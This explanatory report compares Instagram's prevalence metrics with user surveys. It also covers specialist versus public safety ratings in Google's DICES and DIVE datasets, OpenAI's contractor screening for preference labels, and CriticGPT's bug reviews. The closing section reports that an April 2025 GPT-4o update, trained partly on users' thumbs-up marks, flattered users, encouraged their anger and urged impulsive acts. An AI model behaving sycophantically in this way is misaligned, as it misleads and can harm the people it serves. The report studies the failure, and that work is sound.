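| Were the target of bullying | 21.8% | about 12% |
| Felt worse about themselves | 39.4% | about 21% |

Béjar's testimony gives the corrected 13% for unwanted advances but repeats the other two uncorrected figures. The corrected estimates fit the breakdown by sex in Instagram's slides. The slides show that 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls in this age group had been bullied, and that 14.6% of boys and 27.4% of girls had felt worse about themselves.

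### From views to people

Much of the apparent gap comes from comparing a share of views with a share of people. If a share p of views break the rules, each person has n views a week and the violations are spread evenly, the share of people who see at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a prevalence of 0.05% and 2,000 views a week, this is 63%. In practice some people see far more violations than others, which lowers the share who see any. The table keeps prevalence at 0.05% and changes only how many users the violations reach:

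| Views per person per week | Spread over all users | Confined to half of users | Confined to a quarter of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22% | 20% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 63% | 43% | 25% |
| 5,000 | 92% | 50% | 25% |

A large share of users can therefore see a violation every week even when prevalence seems negligible. If violations were spread evenly, more users would see them than reported doing so. At Instagram's published prevalence for bullying, an even spread would expose at least 63% of people with 2,000 views a week, but only 31.1% of 22- to 26-year-olds, the age group with the highest rate, said they had seen somebody bullied.

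The survey's results for hate speech can also be converted into a share of views. CCDH reports that users who had seen hate speech remembered seeing it three or four times in the week on average. If 25.3% of users saw it that often, the average across all users is 0.8 to 1.0 times a week, or 0.04–0.05% of views if each user has 2,000 views a week. That is about twice Instagram's published figure of 0.02%, whereas comparing 25% directly with 0.02% suggests a gap of more than a thousandfold. With 4,000 views a week, the survey's share would be almost the same as Instagram's, and with 1,000 it would be four or five times as high.

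Even if the totals were similar, users and reviewers might have picked out different posts. Users may scroll past posts that break the rules without noticing or minding them.

### Harm that the rules leave out

Some comments and posts hurt users without breaking a rule. When Béjar's 16-year-old daughter posted about cars, someone commented "Get back to the kitchen." Béjar told Zuckerberg that the comment had deeply upset her but was far from violating Meta's policies. Instagram's rules also allow many posts that make teenagers feel worse about themselves, such as flattering holiday photos, which the company could hardly forbid.

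Béjar testified that by 2015 Facebook knew that well over 90% of the issues users reported did not technically violate its policies. Many of these reports were about minor annoyances, so the figure doesn't mean the rules missed 90% of serious harm. Béjar's documents include an analysis of 721,670 reports that 13- and 14-year-olds made about photos in late 2012. In 71% of them, the teenager only wanted to remove a tag or report spam. In another 15.5%, the teenager wanted the photo taken down, usually because they just didn't like it.

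Two other findings are stronger evidence. The content looked benign to Facebook's staff in half of the cases that teenagers called their most intense bad experiences. In research from 2018, Facebook users rated borderline content, which comes close to breaking the rules, just as harmful as content that broke them.

Another part of the gap comes from direct messages, which Meta's prevalence samples do not cover. Of the users who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% said it had happened in direct messages. CCDH puts the share at 60.1% for targets of bullying. Even if reviewers labelled every sampled post correctly, the prevalence figure would leave out most of these experiences.

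Reviewers also lack context that the target has. A photo of an empty chair at a lunch table may be cruel to the pupil who used to sit there, but a reviewer who doesn't know the pupil can't tell. Among targets of bullying, 14.6% knew the other person offline, a higher share than for almost any other problem in the survey. Meta said in 2021 that its prevalence figure for bullying covers only content that reviewers can judge without extra information, such as a report from the target.

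Some of the gap may also come from errors in the survey. The question about sexual advances did not define them, so two teenagers could receive the same message and answer differently. People who had had a bad experience may have been more likely to respond. If they were twice as likely as others, the true rate of unwanted advances among 13- to 15-year-olds would be about 7%, not 13%.

The order of the questions probably pushed the teenage figures the other way. Respondents who reported a problem had to answer follow-up questions before reaching the age question, while those who reported none went straight to it. Only 67.5% of respondents gave their age, and those who reported problems had more chances to drop out first.

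### The case for each measure

Written rules have some advantages over users' reports of their experience. Two reviewers applying the same rule to the same post will usually agree, and people can find out in advance what they may not post. If Meta removed whatever upset somebody, any user could silence another by claiming to be hurt. Meta would also punish many people who meant no harm, since 90% of those whose content other users reported told Facebook they had not intended to upset anyone. Survey answers can also vary between countries because people's standards differ, even if they see the same content.

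Meta denies that it ignored users' experiences. In *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), a company spokesman calls it "absurd" to suggest that user surveys and prevalence metrics conflict, and says Meta acts on both.

These are good reasons to use rules when deciding what to remove, but weaker reasons to use prevalence as the main measure of harm, because Meta can reduce harm without removing anything. According to the survey, 93.8% of unwanted sexual advances came from people the user did not know. If Instagram stopped strangers from messaging teenagers, it could prevent many of these advances without judging any messages, and the improvement would show up in the survey but not in prevalence.

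Béjar argues that companies work on what they measure. He testified that at Meta "a problem that is not measured is a problem that doesn't exist", and that metrics determined how many people worked in a department. If prevalence excludes most of the harm users report, a team can meet its prevalence goals without making users' experiences much better. Béjar accepted that rules were necessary but told Zuckerberg that more content review was not the solution. He wants regulators to make companies publish figures such as the percentage of teenagers who received unwanted sexual advances each quarter.

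Instagram had already set up the survey to measure the effect of recent changes meant to improve well-being. Researchers surveyed both ordinary users and a holdout group who had not received the changes, with samples large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Vague questions and selective responses should affect both groups about equally, so the difference between them is more reliable than either group's rate. Ordinary users reported less disturbing violence and less trouble posting than the holdout group, but more concern about privacy. The researchers found no other significant differences, which suggests that any effect of the changes on bullying or sexual advances was small.

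Béjar testified in August 2026 at a trial in Oakland, California, where several states accused Meta of harming young users. He said that performance reviews for staff who worked on user-facing products depended mostly on the number of users and how long they stayed (ABC News, *Ex-Meta engineer says Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach on kids*, 2026). Meta rejected the states' claims but ended the trial with a $17 billion settlement. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) describes product changes in the settlement, such as daily time limits for children, but no new ways of measuring harm.

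In a separate New Mexico case about Facebook's public statements, jurors in September found 26 of 29 statements deceptive, including some about its policies on hate speech, violence and misinformation (Hendrix, 2026, *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*). However, the state failed to prove that Facebook had made false claims about removing harmful content (Schuettler, 2026, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*). The verdict is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of Meta's prevalence figures.

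Schuettler also reports that Facebook says it removes 99% of the content that violates its standards. If that means 99% of all violations, the figure is a claim about recall. Meta also regularly publishes the share of the content it acted on that it found before anyone reported it. That share is often close to 99% too, but a company could reach it while finding only half of all violations. Neither figure covers harm that the standards don't prohibit.

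### Why a perfect audit would not close the gap

Suppose users point out 1,000 posts that hurt them, and 100 of these break a rule. A moderator labels all 1,000 correctly. A quality worker re-rates them and agrees every time, as do Facebook's own staff, who check the quality worker in the nested audit. The moderator's accuracy, precision and recall are all 100%, but the labels flag only 10% of the posts that hurt someone.

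Using a larger sample, a second independent reviewer or a more senior expert would give the same result, because the reviewers would all apply the same rule. The outside reviews of Meta's figures would not have revealed the problem either, since they examined how the company counts violations of its own rules. The labels are reliable, and they are a valid measure of rule-breaking but not of how many people were hurt.

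To find out how much harm the rules miss, Meta would have to collect users' and reviewers' judgements of the same posts. It could ask users who report a bad experience to identify the post or message, then have reviewers label it without knowing why it is in their queue. A random sample of 1,000 such items would give the share that broke the rules, accurate to within about three percentage points. Facebook's researchers had planned to link survey answers to particular pieces of content. In his email to Zuckerberg, Béjar wrote that nobody at the company knew how much harm the rules missed, and asked him to fund work to find out.

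## Chatbot safety: specialists and the public rate the same conversations

Google researchers have compared specialists' and the public's ratings of the same items, whereas Instagram's survey did not ask users and reviewers to judge the same posts. The comparisons use two datasets, DICES for chatbot conversations and DIVE for AI-generated images. Both projects started from the view that some disagreement between raters reflects real differences in experience or values. That makes raters harder to check, because someone who gives unusual answers may be careless or may have noticed something others missed.

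### DICES: 350 conversations with two sets of labels

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues describe the first dataset in *DICES Dataset* (2023). They started with about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer, and drew two samples:

| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
| Raters recruited | 123, in the US | 173, in the US and India |
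| Raters removed for poor work | 19 | 13 |
| Ratings per conversation | 104 after removals | 60–70 |
| Safety questions | 16 | 24 |
| Safety label from specialists | Every conversation | None |

Most projects of this kind use three to five raters per conversation. The DICES raters judged the chatbot's last reply by answering questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations such as promoting a brand. The researchers counted a "yes" to any question as a rating of "unsafe".

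Some conversations gave raters little information to judge by. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human behaviour, reproduces one in which a user says they are fine and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. One rater might find the reply considerate, while another might find it cold, or even worrying if the user was in distress.

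The specialists were Google's own trust and safety staff, who write the guidelines for raters. One specialist labelled each conversation and gave a reason, and a pool of five then verified the label. Aroyo and colleagues do not report how often the specialists would have disagreed if they had worked separately.

The specialists' label matched the public majority's on 66% of the conversations. On 30%, about 105 conversations, the specialists said "unsafe" and the public majority said "safe". The reverse happened on 4%, about 14 conversations. The way Google drew the sample suggests that the specialists rated about half of the conversations unsafe. If so, the public majority flagged only 40% of the conversations that the specialists rated unsafe, while the specialists agreed with 83% of the public majority's "unsafe" labels.

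Part of this gap comes from using a majority vote. A third of the individual public ratings were "unsafe", but a conversation that 45 of the 104 raters considered unsafe still counts as safe. If a third of the raters were enough to flag a conversation, the public would look much stricter, with fewer conversations unsafe only to the specialists and more unsafe only to the public.

### DIVE: images chosen because people disagreed

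In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues describe DIVE, a set of 1,000 pairs of a text prompt and the image an AI model made from it. They recruited raters in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities, and used the answers of 637 people. Each person judged about 50 pairs, so each pair received about 32 ratings. Raters used a five-point scale to score how harmful they found each image, and then how harmful they thought other people would find it.

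The pairs came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find innocent-looking prompts that produce harmful images. Five "policy raters", trained in safety guidelines, had already labelled each pair. For 24% of the DIVE pairs, most of the five had chosen "unsafe".

Rastogi and colleagues compare the policy raters with the public at several thresholds for how harmful the public had to find an image, and give no single figure for how often the two groups matched. The policy raters missed many of the images that the public considered harmful in the bias category, but fewer of the explicit or violent ones. In DICES, by contrast, the specialists were usually stricter than the public.

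The choice of images probably exaggerates how much the policy raters missed. The researchers wanted images that divide opinion, so they favoured pairs whose earlier labels disagreed. For 366 of the 1,000 pairs, the person who submitted the image had called it unsafe and all five policy raters had called it safe. Judging from the published counts, the policy raters had, by majority vote, called about 53% of the original collection unsafe, more than twice the share in DIVE.

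The researchers selected images partly because the policy raters had passed them, so the selection included some that were passed by mistake. A new set of policy raters would probably have flagged some of these images too, and using their labels would have made the comparison fairer. The public's label was also broad, because the researchers took the higher of each person's two scores, so an image could count as harmful because raters thought it would offend somebody else.

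### Careless raters and unusual ones

Removing raters who disagree with the majority is an easy way to make data look better. Suppose 20 of 100 raters recognise an insult in 30 of 100 conversations, the other 80 see nothing wrong in those 30, and everyone agrees about the rest. Each of the 20 agrees with the majority on 70% of conversations. A rule that removes anyone below 75% agreement would remove all 20, and agreement among the remaining raters would rise to 100%.

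*Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023) cites evidence that relying on Krippendorff's alpha can likewise lead researchers to discard good data on subjective tasks.

For DICES, the researchers looked for raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. They calculated how often each rater spent less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time of two minutes on a conversation. A rater's opinions affect these signs less than they affect agreement with the majority. But according to the published counts, the researchers removed 14 of 61 men and only 5 of 62 women, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. The men may have been more careless, but the researchers may also have removed some who sincerely considered almost everything safe.

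Rastogi and colleagues used a more cautious process for DIVE:

1. They gave each rater five completely harmless pairs as attention checks, such as a photo of a dog.
2. They excluded 20 people who had completed too few ratings or attention checks.
3. Software flagged other raters for mistakes on the attention checks, working too fast, writing few comments, giving inconsistent answers or choosing "not harmful" more than 35 times.
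4. A reviewer read each flagged rater's answers before deciding whether to keep them.

Disagreeing with other raters was not one of the criteria. A flagged rater could stay if their answers made sense, for instance if they had explained an unusual answer or marked it "unsure". The recruitment figures imply that the team excluded about 50 to 110 people in all.

Without the manual review, the limit on "not harmful" answers would have removed people for sharing the specialists' opinion. A person who found only 24% of the images harmful, as the policy raters' majority did, would choose "not harmful" for about 38 of 50 pairs and trigger the flag. But the reviewer has less reason to keep a sincere rater who writes few comments.

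Both teams included the excluded raters' answers in the data they released, so other researchers can check whether the filters changed the results. Showing raters some items twice would also help, because someone with a real minority view should give roughly the same answers again, while someone clicking at random would not. However, a person who always clicks "safe" would also pass this test.

### Comparing groups that disagree internally

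Members of the public disagree with each other as well as with specialists, so a low match rate between the two groups may mostly reflect noise within each group. Cross-replication reliability, which Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo introduced in *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021), makes it possible to separate the two. It works like kappa, but every comparison pairs a rater from one group with a rater from the other:

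cross-replication reliability = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the share of these pairs in which the two labels for the same item differ. Expected disagreement is the share that would differ by chance, calculated by pairing labels regardless of which items they belong to.

An example on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog has four items and two raters in each group. The following labels would produce its figures:

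| Conversation | Specialists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe, unsafe | unsafe, safe |
| 2 | unsafe, safe | unsafe, safe |
| 3 | safe, safe | safe, safe |
| 4 | safe, safe | safe, safe |

Each conversation gives four pairs of a specialist and a member of the public, for 16 pairs in total. Two pairs disagree on conversation 1 and two on conversation 2, so observed disagreement is 4/16, or 0.25. Pairing every specialist label with every public label gives 64 pairs, of which 28 differ, so expected disagreement is 28/64, or 0.4375. Cross-replication reliability is therefore 1 − 0.25/0.4375, or about 0.43.

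That figure describes individual raters. To compare the groups' averages, Wong and colleagues divide it by a number that reflects how consistent each group is:

normalised value = cross-replication reliability / √(reliability of group 1 × reliability of group 2)

Suppose a larger dataset also has a cross-replication reliability of 0.43, and reliability is 0.6 among specialists and 0.4 among the public. The normalised value is then about 0.87. This is an estimate of how strongly the two groups' average ratings would correlate if each group had very many raters. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings, so the groups' averages agree far more closely than single raters do.

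Wong and colleagues tested the method on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, made by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. For awe, reliability was only 0.12 within both Mexico City and Budapest, and cross-replication reliability between them was 0.08. The normalised value was 0.69, so raters in the two cities tended to see awe in the same videos even though individuals often disagreed. For contentment, raters agreed fairly well within Mexico City (0.45) and within Kuala Lumpur (0.64), but cross-replication reliability between those two cities was −0.03. Measuring agreement within one city would not have shown that raters in the other used the label differently.

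The normalised value needs care when reliability is low, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors. For awe, an error of 0.03 in cross-replication reliability would change the normalised value by about 0.25.

Google has also used this approach to test labelling tools for its advertising policies. It compared experts with two groups of generalists, one using the old tools and the other using new ones. The group with the old tools was more consistent than the experts but flagged too many ads. The group with the new tools was less consistent, but its average ratings were much closer to the experts'. If the experts were right about the policy, Google would have drawn the wrong conclusion from consistency alone.

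### Which groups differed most

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues used cross-replication reliability in *GRASP* (2023) to find out which demographic groups in DICES-350 had a distinct view. They divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else. A result above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. Rastogi and colleagues did the same for DIVE. These are some of the most extreme results:

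| Dataset | Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | White men | 0.22 | 0.17 | 1.26 |
| DICES | Latine women | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| DICES | Asian women | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| DIVE | Black raters aged 18–27 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| DIVE | Black raters aged 28–43 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.29 |

White men in DICES were unusually lenient, choosing "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often for all raters. Age and gender made no significant difference on their own, but gender mattered in combination with ethnicity. In DIVE, Black raters were stricter than average.

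The DICES results rest on few people, since only nine of the raters were white men and nine were Asian women. To test whether the patterns could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the demographic details among the raters and recalculated the ratios. Only the ratio for white men remained significant after they corrected for testing many groups. A significant ratio does not show that a group's view deserves special weight, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet separate valuable disagreement from effects such as poor training.

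The differences between groups were also smaller than they might appear from the ratios. Reliability across all DIVE raters was 0.24. For Black raters aged 18 to 27, the most distinctive group in the table, the normalised value is about 0.84 if we use 0.24 as the reliability of everyone else. Their average opinion was therefore still close to everyone else's. Most of the disagreement was between individuals, so recruiting one person from each group would be a poor way to find out what the group thinks.

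Rastogi and colleagues simulated five-person panels to see how much the choice of raters might matter. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters would each be likely to flag 24 to 28 that panels of other raters would pass. These disagreements, about 6% of the images, could matter a lot to the people depicted but would barely change an overall accuracy score.

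### How many raters each item needs

DICES has over 100 ratings for each conversation in its smaller sample, and few organisations could afford that many for thousands of items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues, a team that included Google researchers, therefore studied how best to divide a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item in *Forest vs Tree* (2026). They fitted simulations to real datasets, including DICES, and checked which combinations reliably showed that one AI model was better than another.

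For every dataset, a budget of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough on at least one measure of performance, though not necessarily all, and almost always with more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty, in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), explain that the best way to divide a budget between items and raters depends on what the organisation wants to know. Adding items generally helps more than adding raters if a model only has to match the majority vote, but each item needs more raters if the model has to reflect the range of opinion.

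Take a conversation that 40% of the public considers unsafe. A budget of 1,000 ratings gives these options:

| Raters per conversation | Conversations | Margin of error on the 40% | Chance that most raters say "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | ±43 points | 32% |
| 25 | 40 | ±19 points | 15% |
| 100 | 10 | ±10 points | 2% |

With five raters, the majority label for this conversation is wrong almost a third of the time. That may be acceptable when comparing two models over 200 conversations, because many of the errors cancel out. But five raters are too few to show whether 40% of people object or only 10%, so their labels are a poor test of whether a model can predict the size of a minority.

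The advice to use more than ten raters does not apply to every evaluation. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. That study did not test large panels, and ranking does not require preserving the range of opinion on each document.

An organisation can also use its own data to work out how many raters it needs. Inel and colleagues suggest collecting many ratings for a trial set, then drawing random panels of three, four, five and so on, 100 times for each size. The panel is large enough when the agreement score hardly changes from one draw to the next. However, a stable score can still hide the views of a minority with too few members on the panel.

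### Which questions each group can settle

Specialists are better judges when the answer depends on a written rule or on knowledge that most people lack. One DICES question was whether the chatbot had promoted a brand or a celebrity, which can break a policy without seeming unsafe to an ordinary reader. Coded language is a stronger example, because most people who don't know that neo-Nazis use "88" to mean "Heil Hitler" will see only a number, and asking thousands more of them would make the wrong answer look more certain. Members of the targeted group may know the code too, but they would then be contributing specialist knowledge as well as their own reaction. Judging whether a reply is legal also takes expertise, because how offensive it sounds is not a reliable guide.

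A specialist cannot look up whether a conversation offends somebody or feels harmful to them. Kraus and Kroll, in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025), distinguish tasks with an observable answer, such as counting a name in a document, from tasks that depend on people's own beliefs and experiences. They warn that detailed instructions can produce high agreement among raters on the second kind of task without capturing what the public thinks. In one study of violence on television, researchers who focused on agreement ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

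Members of the public can also misjudge how other people feel, however. Raters in DIVE first reported their own reaction, then predicted other people's. On a scale from 0 to 4, white raters averaged 0.77 for themselves and 1.15 for others, while Black raters averaged 1.20 for themselves. White raters therefore expected others to be more offended than they themselves were, but still slightly underestimated how harmful Black raters found the images.

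The majority of a representative panel can also outvote the people a stereotype targets. If they make up 5% of the population, a panel of 20 will include one of them on average. An organisation that wants to know how they feel has to recruit many more of them, and should not expect them all to agree.

The dispute is easier to resolve if raters answer separate questions instead of a single one about safety:

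| Question | Whose answer should count | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply break the written policy? | Specialists in the policy | A second specialist labels it without seeing the first label |
| Is a claim false, a phrase coded or a statement illegal? | People with the relevant knowledge | They cite evidence that others can examine |
| Does it upset or offend you? | Each person, for themselves | Ask again later |
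| How many people in a group does it upset? | A representative sample of that group | Ask more members |
| Should the policy forbid it? | Whoever is accountable for the policy | Publish the reasons and the evidence from both groups |

Neither the specialists' labels nor the public's can settle which replies an organisation should allow. It may reasonably allow a reply that offends many people, such as an accurate account of a religious controversy, or forbid one that offends nobody, such as dangerous medical advice. Users' votes on chatbot answers can't settle this either, since people may prefer an answer that harms someone else.

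The specialists' reasons could help explain why only they considered 105 DICES conversations unsafe. Google could show those reasons to only half of a new group of public raters. If the reasons changed many people's minds about a coded phrase or a false medical claim, the public had probably lacked information. If people understood the reasons and still called the reply safe, the disagreement would be about the policy, and retraining the raters would only hide it. The raters who saw the reasons would need to answer privately, so that they would be less likely to defer to the specialists.

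## OpenAI's preference labels: researchers, contractors and users

Google's raters judged answers that a chatbot had already given, but OpenAI's labels also affect its chatbots' future answers. OpenAI has collected these labels from its own researchers, contractors and ChatGPT's users, three groups that do not always want the same thing from an answer.

### How choices between answers train a chatbot

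In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read a prompt with two or more answers and choose the best. A reward model learns from these choices to score answers. It calculates the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), and training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices people made. Further training makes the chatbot more likely to write answers with high scores. If raters mistakenly choose a false answer over an accurate one a fifth of the time, the accurate answer still scores 1.4 points higher. But if 60% of raters prefer the false answer because it sounds more confident, the false answer scores 0.4 points higher, and the chatbot learns to give confident false answers even if the same kind of raters make many more choices.

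### Hiring people who agree with the researchers

In an early project on training language models with human feedback, contractors preferred summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI tried to prevent this in its next attempt. The researchers wanted the model's summaries of Reddit posts to be as good as possible in their own judgement, but contractors made most of the comparisons because the researchers did not have time.

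The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and wrote instructions. New contractors then completed paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. Between 10% and 20% of each contractor's questions came from a shared pool, which showed how often contractors agreed with each other. The researchers occasionally answered questions too.

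Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. The actual rates were:

| Who | Which comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors with researchers | Summaries from one early model | 77% |
| Researchers with each other | Summaries from the same model | 73% |
| Contractors with researchers | Training data (estimate) | 73% |
| Contractors with each other | Training data | 72% |
| Researchers with each other | Comparisons they had discussed | About 95% |

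The researchers' judgement was the standard, but researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons they had not discussed, with a standard error of four points. Contractors agreed with researchers on 77%, with a standard error of two points, so their rate is not reliably higher. Stiennon and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to difficult, subjective comparisons.

On part of the training data, the majority choice of three contractors matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one contractor. If all the disagreement came from independent mistakes, three votes would have raised the figure to about 78%. The actual figure was close to this, which suggests that the contractors rarely made the same mistake unless the researchers made it too. OpenAI still usually bought one label per comparison so that it could have more comparisons. Dropping the contractors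 with the lowest agreement rates did not improve the reward model, perhaps because OpenAI had already screened all of them.

Contractors preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the dataset's human-written summaries. The researchers suspected a mistake and examined a sample of 143 judgements. In 20 of them, contractors had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. Of the 20 human-written summaries in these comparisons, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The summaries were probably highlights from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. If OpenAI had scored its contractors against them, it would have counted correct judgements as errors.

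The researchers also checked for gradual changes in the contractors' standards. Most batches included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries, and the contractors chose each source at a roughly constant rate.

OpenAI used a similar process to choose about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and OpenAI measured how often they agreed with its researchers on both tasks. Applicants also wrote answers to sensitive requests, which the researchers graded out of seven. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The cutoffs were roughly 75% agreement and a grade of six.

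The contractors who passed OpenAI's screening agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A second, unscreened group from the same suppliers agreed on 77.3%. The gap is larger than the margins of error, so there is no sign that screening made contractors more consistent. However, the screening was mainly meant to find people who noticed harmful content, and the two groups may have compared different answers.

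Each contractor ranked four to nine answers at a time. Nine answers make 36 pairs, and usually only one contractor labelled them, so a single misunderstanding could affect all 36 comparisons. The definition of a good answer also changed during the project, from putting helpfulness first in the training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A careful contractor could therefore have been right both to prefer an answer when labelling training data and to reject it in the evaluation.

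DeepMind set a higher standard for the raters of GopherCite, a model that supports its answers with quotations. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes a pool of "super raters", contractors who had matched the researchers' preferences on 85% of a test set. These raters supplied all the training data.

### Agreement that selection creates

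Hiring raters who agree with the researchers raises the agreement measured later, just as removing raters who disagree with the majority does. Suppose half of all applicants share the researchers' taste for thorough answers and agree with them on 85% of comparisons. The other half prefer short answers and agree on 60%. Each applicant judges 50 comparisons, and the organisation hires those who match the researchers on at least 75%. About 97% of the first group pass, but only 1% of the second. Average agreement with the researchers is 72.5% among applicants and about 85% among those hired, almost none of whom prefer short answers. If half of the product's users prefer short answers, the applicants represented users better than the hired raters do.

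The entry test also overstates how often those who pass agree with the researchers. If every applicant had an underlying agreement rate of 75%, about half would pass by luck. Their test scores would average about 80%, but their agreement would fall back to 75% once they started work. OpenAI's summarisation team guarded against this by continuing to measure agreement during the project.

Selecting contractors for their agreement with researchers makes sense when the researchers are the authority on the task, as they were for the summaries. It is harder to justify for a chatbot that is supposed to do what its users want. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had trained InstructGPT on the preferences of their contractors and of the OpenAI researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions. They added that contractors had to guess what a user wanted from the prompt alone.

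OpenAI's researchers tested whether the labels reflected only the tastes of the people who supplied them. The unscreened contractors preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened ones did. The researchers also divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the labels from four groups at a time. These models predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors whose labels they were trained on.

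This is good evidence that the labels did not just reflect the tastes of a few individuals, but it is little evidence of what users prefer. The unscreened contractors were also doing paid work for OpenAI, and InstructGPT was so much better than GPT-3 that people with different tastes could have preferred it. A more direct test would be to ask the person who wrote each prompt to choose between the same two answers, without seeing the contractor's choice.

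### Planting bugs in code

Those checks compared one opinion with another. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) planted errors so that they knew the right answers, much as organisations put seeded items in a rater's queue. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written and described it as if they had found it in a review. Other contractors then reviewed the code. They came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They typically spent about 50 minutes on a review and could run the code.

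Even so, they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI had trained to criticise answers. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews. They rank gaps in people's knowledge, for example of particular code libraries, second and the difficulty of the bugs third.

OpenAI asked contractors to check that a model missed each planted bug at least once in three attempts. This made the test harder for the models, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce it. But CriticGPT also had an advantage, because it had been trained mostly on planted bugs. Contractors preferred the models' reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 63% of the time for errors ChatGPT had made by itself. The second set favours human reviewers, because a person had already noticed every error in it.

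Some contractors wrote their reviews by editing a draft from CriticGPT. Their reviews were much more complete than those of people working alone and about as complete as the model's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the model's reviews, but more than the reviews people wrote unaided. These contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they improved its precision more than its recall. Lawyers who screen a classifier's selections also improve precision more than recall.

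Planted bugs are a good way to measure recall, but measuring precision still depends on human judgement, because the code may contain bugs that nobody planted. Somebody has to decide whether each comment that doesn't match a planted bug is right. Contractors who compared their own descriptions of the bugs with the models' reviews tended to rate their own more highly than independent raters did. OpenAI therefore did not let anyone rate their own reviews in the final evaluation.

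McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the model flagged a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the model's comments. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without the comments, second contractors rated "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time.

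The 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had criticised, so it does not establish a fourfold improvement. If CriticGPT criticised a quarter of all the answers, its comments would have exposed problems in 6% of them, no more than people found without it. Some contractors may also have deferred to persuasive but mistaken comments. OpenAI could measure this by attaching deliberately false comments to some sound answers and counting how often the ratings fall.

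By August 2025 OpenAI was also using people to check a model's judgements. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a model with web access that looks for factual errors in ChatGPT's answers. People who independently assessed the same claims agreed with the model 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the model tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did.

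If the model was right in 70% of the disagreements, it was wrong on at least 7.5% of all claims and the people were wrong on at least 17.5%. Both error rates could be higher, because OpenAI does not report re-examining claims on which the model and the people agreed. The people assessed only claims that the model had extracted, so this check would not reveal errors in claims it had skipped.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

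ChatGPT's users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI used these marks as an additional reward when training an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update reached all users on 25 April. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

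An invented example shows how this could happen. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 with users. If users' marks count for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

The update did well in most of OpenAI's tests before the launch, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said users preferred the answers of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

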